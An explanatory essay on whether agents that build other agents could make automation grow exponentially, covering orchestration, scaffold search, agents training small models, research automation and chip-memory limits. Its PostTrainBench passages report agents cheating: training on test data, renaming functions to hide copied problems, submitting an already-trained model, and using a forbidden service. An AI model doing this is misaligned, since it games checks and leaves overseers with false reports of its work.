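# Whether AI agents that build other agents could make automation grow exponentially, and how compute and cost limit it

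## The argument for exponential automation and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses tools and acts on the results until it finishes a task. Companies can run many copies of an agent at once, and an agent can set up other agents for particular jobs. Some forecasters conclude that automation could grow exponentially (by a constant percentage each year) or even faster, as agents build new agents that earn money or improve the technology. Others expect this growth to stall because every running copy needs part of an expensive chip and much work is hard to divide among copies.

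A company might ask an agent to automate its invoicing. The agent reads the finance team's procedures and a few hundred old invoices. It then writes instructions for a narrower agent to take the supplier, amount and due date from each invoice, find the matching purchase order, prepare the payment, and ask a person about anything unusual. It also writes small programs for the new agent to search the order database, and tests based on past invoices whose correct handling the company already knows. Once the new agent passes the tests, the first agent starts fifty copies of it. The first agent then repeats the process for the department that chases late payments.

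Agents that automate work already exist, as do methods for agents to build new skills and other agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, reported on a commercial product whose agents read invoices, match them against purchase orders and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent can handle a task that none of its existing skills covers. The agent drafts a new skill and tests it in isolation, then either keeps the skill or discards it and passes the task to a person. *ReCreate* (2026) describes an agent whose only job is to create other agents and revise them after studying where they succeeded and failed. The argument for exponential automation also depends on whether the skills and agents built this way are any good, which is a separate question.

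### Models, agents and the chips that run them

The *model* is the trained network at the core of an agent, in effect a very large file of numbers called weights. *Training* is the computation that sets the weights, and *inference* is any later use of the trained model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars, but an invoicing agent can run on a model that someone else has already trained. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, so the fifty invoicing agents are fifty instances with the same weights.

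On its own, a model can answer a question or summarise a document. To complete a whole job, it needs a *scaffold* (many developers say "harness"), meaning the instructions, tools, memory and code around it. In the invoicing case, the first agent wrote a scaffold and did not train any model. *A harness for every task* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a commercial version of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model writes a short program for the task, and that program starts and coordinates other agents.

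A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts and instructs to do part of its task. The *orchestrator* is the agent that divides the task, starts the subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's Claude Code gives each subagent its own instructions and tools, and by default allows at most 20 to run at once in a session. For larger jobs, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a limit of 1,000 agents per run, intended to prevent "runaway loops".

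Models read and write text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one, and developers usually charge by the token. An agent's *working context* is all the text it can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the invoice, and the results its tools have returned. *Compute* is the processing capacity, mostly from AI chips, that training and inference use. The most important part of the chip for running many agents is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the fast memory that holds the model's weights and each agent's working context.

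Figures from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) show why fifty copies of an agent take far less memory than fifty separate models. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes. Fifty agents on the same rack of chips can share one set of weights, so each adds only the memory for its own working context. With a context of 8,000 tokens, that is about 0.28 gigabytes per agent, or 14 gigabytes for all fifty. At 128,000 tokens, which Epoch AI uses to represent heavy agent work, fifty contexts take more than 220 gigabytes. Copying an agent therefore takes almost no resources, but running the copy takes up scarce memory for as long as it works.

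### The six premises

Getting from fifty invoicing agents to an economy in which automation compounds takes six premises.

1. An agent can build a working agent for a new job. "Working" is the demanding word, since a new agent whose output people must check line by line saves little. Errors can also build up if agents build agents that build agents. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, does the arithmetic for techniques meant to keep AI systems true to their makers' intentions: one that is 99.9% accurate in each generation falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

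2. There is compute to run the new agents. A company with fifty agents can rent room for fifty more. Every company cannot do so at once unless the chips exist.

3. The agents' work is worth more than it costs. Fifty agents may clear the whole invoice backlog, and the fifty-first then has nothing to do but run up a bill. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* makes the same point about the whole economy: growth in purely digital workers ends when one more chip earns less than it costs to produce.

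4. Extra agents add output instead of repeating work. Invoices divide well, because nobody needs to know about invoice 212 to process invoice 213. Fifty agents on a single legal dispute would mostly read the same documents.

5. All this holds across most kinds of work. Clark expects an economic version of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If agents did 90% of a process instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the process would run ten times faster and no more.

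6. The agents' work enlarges the supply of compute, or cuts the need for it, fast enough to sustain growth. Agents might earn the money that buys chips, help to design and manufacture them, or do research that lets the same chips run more or better agents. The research route is known as the software feedback loop.

In security testing, "self-replication" means that a system copies itself without permission. Whether a system can do that is a separate question from whether agents that people have asked for can multiply useful work.

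### Three things that might grow

Claims about exponential automation often conflate three quantities: the number of agents, the amount of work they do, and the share of tasks that people no longer perform.

The number of agents is the easiest measure of automation to obtain and probably the least informative. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each continuously running session of a model as one agent, so a session looping unproductively counts the same as one doing useful engineering. The number of agents could double while the work done rises by only a tenth, if the additional agents duplicate each other's work or wait for someone's approval.

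The amount of work done is closer to what matters, but it needs a unit. A firm might count invoices processed, hours of human labour replaced, or money earned, and these measures can diverge. For example, an agent that makes invoice processing almost free may process ten times as many documents without adding much value.

The share of tasks automated cannot grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. A share that starts at 5% and doubles every year reaches 80% after four years and has no room for a fifth doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, recount a result from growth theory, known as a Baumol effect, in which essential tasks that resist improvement hold the economy back even when machines do nearly everything else. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a more favourable case, where accumulating data and capital keep widening the range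 of tasks that machines can perform, until output becomes unbounded in finite time. In that model, data alone or capital alone produces only finite growth.

### Linear, exponential and explosive growth

Suppose a company has 100 agents, 50 in each of two departments, and adds 20 in the first year. Three growth rules fit that first year equally well.

| Year | Linear: 20 more each year | Exponential: 20% more each year | Explosive: the percentage rises |
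|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 144 | 150 |
| 3 | 160 | 173 | 200 |
| 4 | 180 | 207 | 300 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 600 |
| 6 | 220 | 299 | no finite value |

Under exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, here about 3.8 years, while under explosive growth each doubling is quicker than the last. The first takes three years, the second eighteen months and the third nine months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last entry only marks the date by which something outside the formula must have slowed the growth. The early rows are worth remembering when reading forecasts, because after two years the exponential and explosive columns differ by six agents, and few real data series are clean enough to show a gap that small.

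The invoicing example above shows linear growth. A builder that sets up fifty invoicing agents a week keeps adding fifty a week, however good they are, because those agents do not build anything. Growth compounds only if new agents help make the next ones, by becoming builders themselves, earning money that pays for more agents, or improving the technology.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the route through money into an equation. The stock of digital workers, L, changes according to

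dL/dt = s·f·Y/c − δL

Here Y is the economy's output, s the fraction of output invested, f the fraction of investment that goes to AI, c the cost of a digital worker who does as much as one human, and δ the rate at which the stock wears out. More workers raise output, which pays for more workers. They calculate that, even without technological progress, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if c were below roughly $150,000 × s^(10/7). They roughly estimate c at $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and the assumption that AI software is as efficient as the human brain. At that cost, investing 20% of output would be enough to reach this growth rate.

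The result depends heavily on two of the six premises. Digital workers must be able to replace people across the economy, and their price must stay constant however many the economy buys. Erdil and Besiroglu call constant hardware prices a conservative assumption. That is true given the long record of falling prices, but it may not be during a shortage of memory chips. Erdil and Besiroglu also call any growth above 30% a year explosive, so the term includes a steady 35%, which is ordinary exponential growth as the table defines it.

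For the percentage growth rate to keep rising, the economy needs increasing returns, meaning that twice the inputs yield more than twice the output. 80,000 Hours explains that twice as many robotic workers with twice as many factories produce about twice as much, so growth is fast but still exponential. If the workers also invent better tools, each becomes more productive as their number grows, and growth accelerates. Mathematically, dY/dt is proportional to Y raised to a power greater than 1. The explosive column of the table uses a power of 2. New ideas get harder to find, which Erdil and Besiroglu account for with an estimate from US data. Growth still accelerates in their model as long as doubling the stock of machines, with technology unchanged, raises output by more than about 60%.

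### A short burst or lasting growth

A short burst of growth requires only the first four premises to hold, and only in one line of work. If someone finds a job that agents do well, spare chips are available, the work pays, and it can be split into independent parts, the number of agents grows as fast as the builder can set them up.

Such a burst could be very fast but would end soon. Fifty agents that doubled every day would number about 52 million after twenty days. Li and Bye estimate that the compute produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, so daily doubling would exhaust that supply in about three weeks if every chip were free at the start. Monthly doubling would delay this until around the second year. After that, how fast agents can copy each other no longer affects their number, which grows with the supply of chips and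 how efficiently those chips run models.

That pace is already exponential. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. But Li and Bye describe the spending behind the build-out as a bet on work that agents will do later. A steep rise in the number of agents over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence for the argument, because investors could fund it without any feedback from the agents. A rise funded by the agents' own earnings or made possible by their research would be better evidence.

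Growth lasts only if all six premises hold and the first four keep holding as the numbers get larger. Automation has to cover many kinds of work because any single kind runs out, as the invoices did. The supply of compute matters because nothing else in the list replaces a chip that is already fully used. How far one input can substitute for another is disputed, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this question for AI research. If research labour and compute are complements, meaning more of one is of little use without more of the other, a growing population of AI researchers ends up waiting for chips to run its experiments, and the growth fizzles out. If they are substitutes, the researchers can make up for missing chips by designing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones, and the growth can continue on existing hardware.

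## How one agent makes another, and how well it works

Developers use "building" an agent to mean four different things, and whether an agent can build a working agent for a new job depends on which one they mean.

| Act | What is new | What the building costs | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting another copy | Only the task | Almost nothing | The copy has the same abilities and makes the same errors |
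| Giving a copy a new role | Instructions, tools and working context | The tokens needed to write and test the instructions | What the model can already do when well instructed |
| Searching for a better scaffold | The code and tools around the model | Many test runs, from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | The model, and the quality of the test that guides the search |
| Training a model | The weights | Under $60 for a narrow change to a small model, billions for a new frontier model | Data, compute and the builder's research judgement |

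Some cases are hard to classify. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models act as orchestrators, defines a subagent by its role, underlying model, tools and local context, all of which the orchestrator chooses during the task. The orchestrator may choose a cheaper model for a simple lookup, but it does not make a new model.

Under this definition, a subagent that runs for two minutes counts as an agent, but it would take 720 of them, one after another, to equal a single agent that runs all day. Agent-hours (one agent running continuously for one hour) are therefore a better measure of capacity than the number of agents.

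A specialist that differs from its maker only in its instructions, like the invoicing agent, is a harder case. If someone pasted its instructions and tools into the maker's context, the maker would probably process invoices about as well. The maker has really built a document and some small programs. These can still be valuable, because the company can reuse them every day and each new copy starts with a short, relevant context. But instructions cannot make any of these agents do more than their shared model can, and an error from the model will recur in every copy.

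*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can train small AI models. After failing repeatedly, one agent submitted a finished model that the original developer had already trained. This broke the rules of the test, though a company that only wanted a working model might have been satisfied with it. The difference between training a model and reusing one matters for the growth argument, because agents can find ready-made parts only as long as someone else keeps making them.

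### Subagents and trained orchestrators

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a main agent write a research paper. Once it had a draft, it could call a subagent with an unusually narrow role, which was to review the paper. The reviewer saw only the completed draft and a conference's review form, and was told to judge the paper as a qualified referee would. After it filled in the form, the main agent revised the paper and the cycle began again. The separate role was mostly meant to limit what the reviewer knew, since a reviewer that has not seen the main agent's plans cannot use them to excuse a weak experiment.

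The reviewer did its job fairly well. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The main agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues designed the reviewer's role themselves, so the case doesn't show how well an agent designs a subagent.

The leading companies already run several agents together routinely. About two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more at once at peak times in October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* notes that OpenAI's count includes subagents that other agents start.

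Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained its K2.5 model to delegate. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, an orchestrator receives a task during training and may start subagents for parts of it. Training changes the orchestrator's weights but not the subagents', so any improvement comes from better delegation.

This training can fail in two ways. The orchestrator may do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Or it may start many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way, because training rewards it for starting them. The reward has three terms to deal with this:

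reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_parallel rewards starting subagents, r_finish rewards the subtasks they complete, and r_perf rewards the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two rewards, to zero, so only r_perf remains by the end of training.

Moonshot also measures the orchestrator's speed in "critical steps". At each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose an orchestrator spends two steps dividing a search among ten subagents and three steps combining their findings. If nine subagents need 20 steps each and the tenth needs 60, the agents take 245 steps in total, but only 65 are critical. An eleventh subagent would reduce the critical steps only if it took over some of the slowest one's work.

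K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. On broad searches, it needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same level of performance. Moonshot also reports an 80% cut in running time, which would be a factor of five, so these figures are best read as approximate. They also measure time rather than cost. Somebody still has to pay for the 245 steps in the example above, and the figures don't show whether large teams get more done for the money. In Kimi's introduction to the feature, Moonshot recommends it for work that splits into parallel parts.

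The successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) rates the evidence for K2.6 as somewhat weaker because it comes from product material rather than a technical report. If the maximum figures apply together, each subagent averages about 15 steps in K2.5 and 13 in K2.6. Moonshot has made the teams larger, but the subagents are still short-lived helpers, and nothing in the training method equips them to build other agents.

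### Searching for a better scaffold

People usually improve a scaffold by trial and error, and an agent can do the same. Hu, Lu and Clune's *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) was an early demonstration. A "meta agent" writes the program for a new agent, and the system tests that agent on sample problems and stores the program with its score. The meta agent then reads the stored programs and writes another. The best agent found this way scored about 14 percentage points above the best hand-designed one on a set of multilingual maths problems. Each search cost roughly $300 to $500.

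The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, describes a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. The system picks an agent from its archive, and the agent studies records of its failures and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The run cost about $22,000.

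This comes closer to the growth argument than a swarm does, since each new agent can build the next. But the model inside the agents stayed the same and, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so did parts of the search process. The agents improved their tools and working methods, and so made better use of abilities the model already had.

In 2026, researchers extended the search to other parts of the scaffold. AIDE2, from the company Weco, revises the tools and instructions of a system that runs machine-learning experiments. According to Kirgis and colleagues, AIDE2 tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the ones that score better, which should make it harder for a change to succeed by fitting a single test. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) is about automatically evolving coding agents' scaffolds, and *AutoSwarm* (2026) is about automatically designing whole swarms.

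How much the scaffold matters varies greatly between models. Rank and colleagues ran the same models in different scaffolds, on a test where a score of 7.5% meant no improvement. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's scaffold and OpenCode. Qwen3 Max, a weaker model, scored only 7.4% even in Anthropic's scaffold.

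The gains carry over to some extent. Agents from both *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* kept an advantage on tasks outside the original search and with other underlying models. It is less clear how long such an advantage lasts as models improve. In May 2026, Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* listed GLM-4.7 at about 20% with a basic scaffold and 31.9% with ANDES, a human-designed method for generating training data. With ANDES, it scored above Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported a higher score, 36.5%, for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary coding scaffold, measured against the same reference score for official models. I would not treat the scaffold gains as permanent, because part of the search has to start again with each new model.

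### Agents that train models

Only training changes a model's weights, so only training can produce a model with abilities its predecessor lacked. Most of the evidence concerns *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant.

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues give an agent a raw model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one test to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. The agent gets no starter code or training data. Four raw models and seven tests make 28 combinations.

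In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the raw model Gemma-3-4B at writing short programs. It measured a starting score of zero, found a public dataset, and wrote a training script with a filter to remove problems that appeared in the test. It started training on about 203,000 examples, but nearly six hours later the job hit a time limit when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and reached 28.7%. A final round raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. Official post-trained models averaged 71.5% on the same test.

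In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all combinations. The raw models scored 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Showing the raw models a few worked examples, with no training, raised their score to 18.1%, and most of the agents Rank and colleagues tested did no better. Because so much of the gain came from formatting, the researchers expected scores of around 30% to be relatively easy to reach.

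Agents beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for software. Google's own version scored 67%. The comparison favours the agent, though, because Google was training a general assistant and the agent had to optimise for only one test.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap between the raw models and the official versions. *TrainExplorer* gives results for three of the four raw models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the raw model and 44.8% for the official version. That closed about four fifths of the gap. The best agent in March had closed a little over a third, although that figure is an average over all four models.

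| Test | How the benchmark grades it | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Exact match | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School maths | Exact match | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Graduate-level science | Exact match | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | A model applies a checklist | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Programming | Tests run on the code | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Competition maths | Exact match | 15.0 | 26.7 |
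| Creative writing | A model compares two texts | 13.6 | 49.2 |

The largest gap by far is in creative writing, where the agent has no simple right answer to train towards. Other agents had different weak points. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 37.2% on creative writing and beat the official model on health advice, but scored only 47% on function calling. Kimi K3 scored zero on function calling. Anyone relying on one of these agents would have to check every model it produced. AINews (2026) reports that in a five-hour version of the benchmark that OpenAI ran, GPT-5.6 Sol beat its predecessor but often relied on narrow strategies and sometimes overfitted, fitting the training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

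Having Claude Opus 4.6 train a model cost less than $60 on average. All 28 combinations together cost $600 to $750 in model fees and up to about $840 in chip rental. Official post-training, by comparison, takes thousands of chip-hours.

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card, its technical and safety report on the models, does not mention Sol's contribution, so it is hard to judge how much of the work Sol did.

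In all these cases, the agent trained a smaller model than the one it ran on. A four-billion-parameter model that is good at function calling cannot replace GPT-5.6 Sol and train the next model, so the chain ends after one generation. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) addresses part of this problem by generating many post-training tasks and using records of agents working on them to train a model to do post-training. If that worked well enough, an agent could pass on its ability to build models, not just its ability to do a particular job.

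Cheating is a more immediate problem. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run for violations, and it flagged 23 cases of agents training on test data. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in the test problems, which made the copied problems harder to notice. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working context.

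Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results give only mixed support for this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no violations. Cheating is a problem for premise 1 whichever agents do it most, because a model that has memorised the test appears to work until someone tries to use it.

### How much of AI research agents can do

Post-training a small model mostly means applying known methods. To build better agents indefinitely, agents would also have to find new ones.

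PostTrainBench showed little sign of this in March 2026. The agents could choose any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, which here meant rewarding the model for correct answers, as a second stage after fine-tuning. The agents spent most of their effort improving the training data and adjusting settings. Rank and colleagues expect that matching the official models will probably take more than this, such as reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model's outputs, or an entirely new method.

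Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers, chosen because neither had a single score to improve. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model fees and access to chips. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. The two papers' authors then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

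Both agents' papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what to do. They began with hypotheses similar to the human authors' own, then rejected the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours, even though their AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. They also stopped with most of their money unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives their spending as $1,130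 and $1,235.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Still, the verdicts were clear, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced nearly all the same failures. Repeating the experiment with the newest models would be useful, since both models tested now have successors.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more work because it draws on the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may account for only part of the rise.

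The rates vary widely by task type. The table combines OpenAI's figures with those from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

| Type of task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
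| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at building the systems that other AI work depends on. OpenAI's researchers still find them useful. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model.

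Ideas for new models still come mostly from people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited every central idea to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety-monitoring researchers said that all the ideas they named for both models came from people. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

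How much this matters depends on what AI research consists of. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of it reduces to software engineering. Clark similarly argues that AI systems already automate a major component of AI development, because they write most of the code and, increasingly, the tests. If they are right, agents could greatly speed up the creation of better models without having many original ideas. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a known score.

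I don't expect the existing studies to settle this, since nobody has a good measure of how the work divides. Epoch AI has started on one by listing more than sixty AI research tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Google's assessment of its own model is more cautious than Clark's. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

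### Why automatic checks help so much

In most of the successes above, a computer could score each attempt. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction between tasks with easily verified results and the rest of research.

If an agent builds a working product in 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a reliable test can pick it out. Without a test, the agent can't tell which of the ten to keep, so its chance stays at 20%. A test therefore lets an agent use more computation to get more reliable results. Scaffold search and autoresearch both work this way. Autoresearch is an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents repeatedly edit the training code of a small model and check whether the result improves. Towards AI's *GPT-5.4 and the Arrival of AI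 Self-Improvement?* (2026) describes the improvements the agents found as real and transferable.

A flawed test removes much of this benefit. If one product in five works, and the test passes every good product but also one bad product in ten, only 71% of the products that pass will work (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08)). More attempts will not raise that figure. If each product then builds the next, and a faulty one spoils everything after it, the chance that all five products in a five-generation chain work is about 19%. Builders that learn to exploit the test's flaws, as some did in PostTrainBench, lower that chance further.

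Research papers are hard to check in this way. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, which may mean that AI can judge research better than it can produce it. If so, developers could use such reviewers to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognize good research or would reject any paper.

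Automatic checking is not enough on its own. The agents in PostTrainBench could score every attempt, but in March the best of them averaged less than half the official models' score. In OpenAI's figures, agents did worst at writing code for running models, even though such code is easier to test than a written explanation. This may be because the code has to meet many requirements at once, such as speed, memory use and compatibility with older systems, and a simple test covers only a few.

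For most new jobs, someone also has to create the test. The builder of the invoicing agent could use past invoices. Where no such record exists, the builder must work out what counts as good performance and write a test for it. OpenAI's closest category to this task, building environments for training and evaluation, has a success rate of 29%. Those environments are probably much harder to build than a test for an invoicing agent, but the low figure suggests that agents still need people to define success in many of the jobs they might automate.

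## How many agents the world's chips can run

Because every running copy occupies part of a chip, the number of agents that can run at once depends on how much chip capacity exists, how much of it goes to agents, and how much each agent uses:

number of agents = inference capacity × share given to agents ÷ capacity each agent uses

*Inference capacity* is the amount of model output that a stock of chips can sustain, and it can be measured in tokens per second. The maximum number of agents is the total capacity multiplied by the share available to agents, divided by the tokens per second each agent needs. If the total capacity is 6 billion tokens per second, agents get 20% of it, and each agent needs 35 tokens per second, the chips can run about 34 million agents.

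Copying an agent changes none of the three terms. An agent that builds other agents can fill idle chips, but once the chips are full, each new agent has to wait or slow the others down. In the model from Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous short requests, before allowing for real-world inefficiencies. Doubling the requests to 1,740 leaves the rack's output at roughly 670,000 tokens a second and halves the speed of every request.

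Growth in computing capacity, in the share given to agents, and in software efficiency multiply together. If capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year, the share given to agents rises from 20% to 25%, and better software halves the capacity each agent uses, the number of agents can grow 8.5-fold (3.4 × 1.25 × 2).

The share of the world's AI chips that run agents can grow only until it reaches 100%. Going from 20% to 100% is a fivefold increase, or a little over two doublings. Agents have room to expand at first, since Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute. It lists smaller language-model developers, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems among the likely users of the rest. Agents could outbid some of these users. But the companies that make the agents can't use every chip to run them, because they also need chips for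 the training and experiments that produce better agents.

### One agent that doubles every hour

Suppose an agent running on a frontier model takes an hour to set up a copy of itself, and every agent keeps copying itself at that rate. One agent would become about 1,000 after ten hours and about a million after twenty. Li and Bye's estimate, explained below, implies that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run roughly 33 million to 170 million such agents. The agents would reach the lower figure after about 25 hours and the higher one after a little more than 27.

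If capacity then grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, and the other two terms stay the same, the next doubling takes 6.8 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3.4), about 5,000 times as long as the doublings on the first day.

Changing the starting point makes little difference. A company that begins with 1,000 agents reaches the ceiling ten hours sooner. With a ceiling of 1.9 billion agents, which Li and Bye estimate for a more efficient model, growth would not slow until about the 31st hour. Real conditions would be less favourable than the example, since many of those chips do not exist yet and most of those that do are already used for other work.

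Slower copying would not change the outcome much either. Even at weekly doublings, 27 of them take only about six months.

### Counting agents from memory shipments

Li and Bye start with memory, because they regard high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in making AI chips. Their estimate has four steps.

1. They project how much HBM manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. They work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could supply. A GB300 carries about 288 gigabytes, so by simple division an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) is enough for about 3.5 million of them.
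3. They multiply the number of chips by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once.
4. They convert agents into working hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week.

By this estimate, the most capable models could work as many hours per week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing by 4.2 gives the 33 million to 170 million agents in the doubling example. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

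Using measured results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, they calculate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which together would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. That is between 11 and 58 times as many agents as the most capable models allow. The choice of model affects the count far more than a year's growth in chip production does, but it also affects what the agents can do. Running more DeepSeek agents doesn't help with jobs they can never finish. On other jobs, if a DeepSeek agent needs 60 times as many hours as a frontier agent because it works slowly or has to start again after errors, the DeepSeek agents will get less done in total despite their greater number.

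The estimate is an upper limit for two reasons. Li and Bye note that building data centres could delay the chips' use, and the estimate is based on every chip running agents. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that 20% of the compute goes to inference that earns money. Applying that share to the frontier estimate leaves about 7 million to 34 million agents, which is still a very large workforce in hours. Whether anyone would pay for those hours depends on prices and revenue, which are covered under the third premise.

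### Why memory limits the number of agents

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, which is mostly arithmetic, and stores the results in HBM as the *KV cache*. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights and the agent's entire cache from memory, so they spend most of this stage moving data.

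Many agents can share one reading of the weights. A GB200 rack can move up to 576 terabytes a second, so it can read Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights in just under a millisecond, whether it is serving one agent or hundreds. But each agent has its own cache, so every additional agent adds to the data the rack must move for every token.

Epoch AI compared this model of inference with 111 real test runs and found that it was too optimistic. The model fit the data best with racks achieving about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

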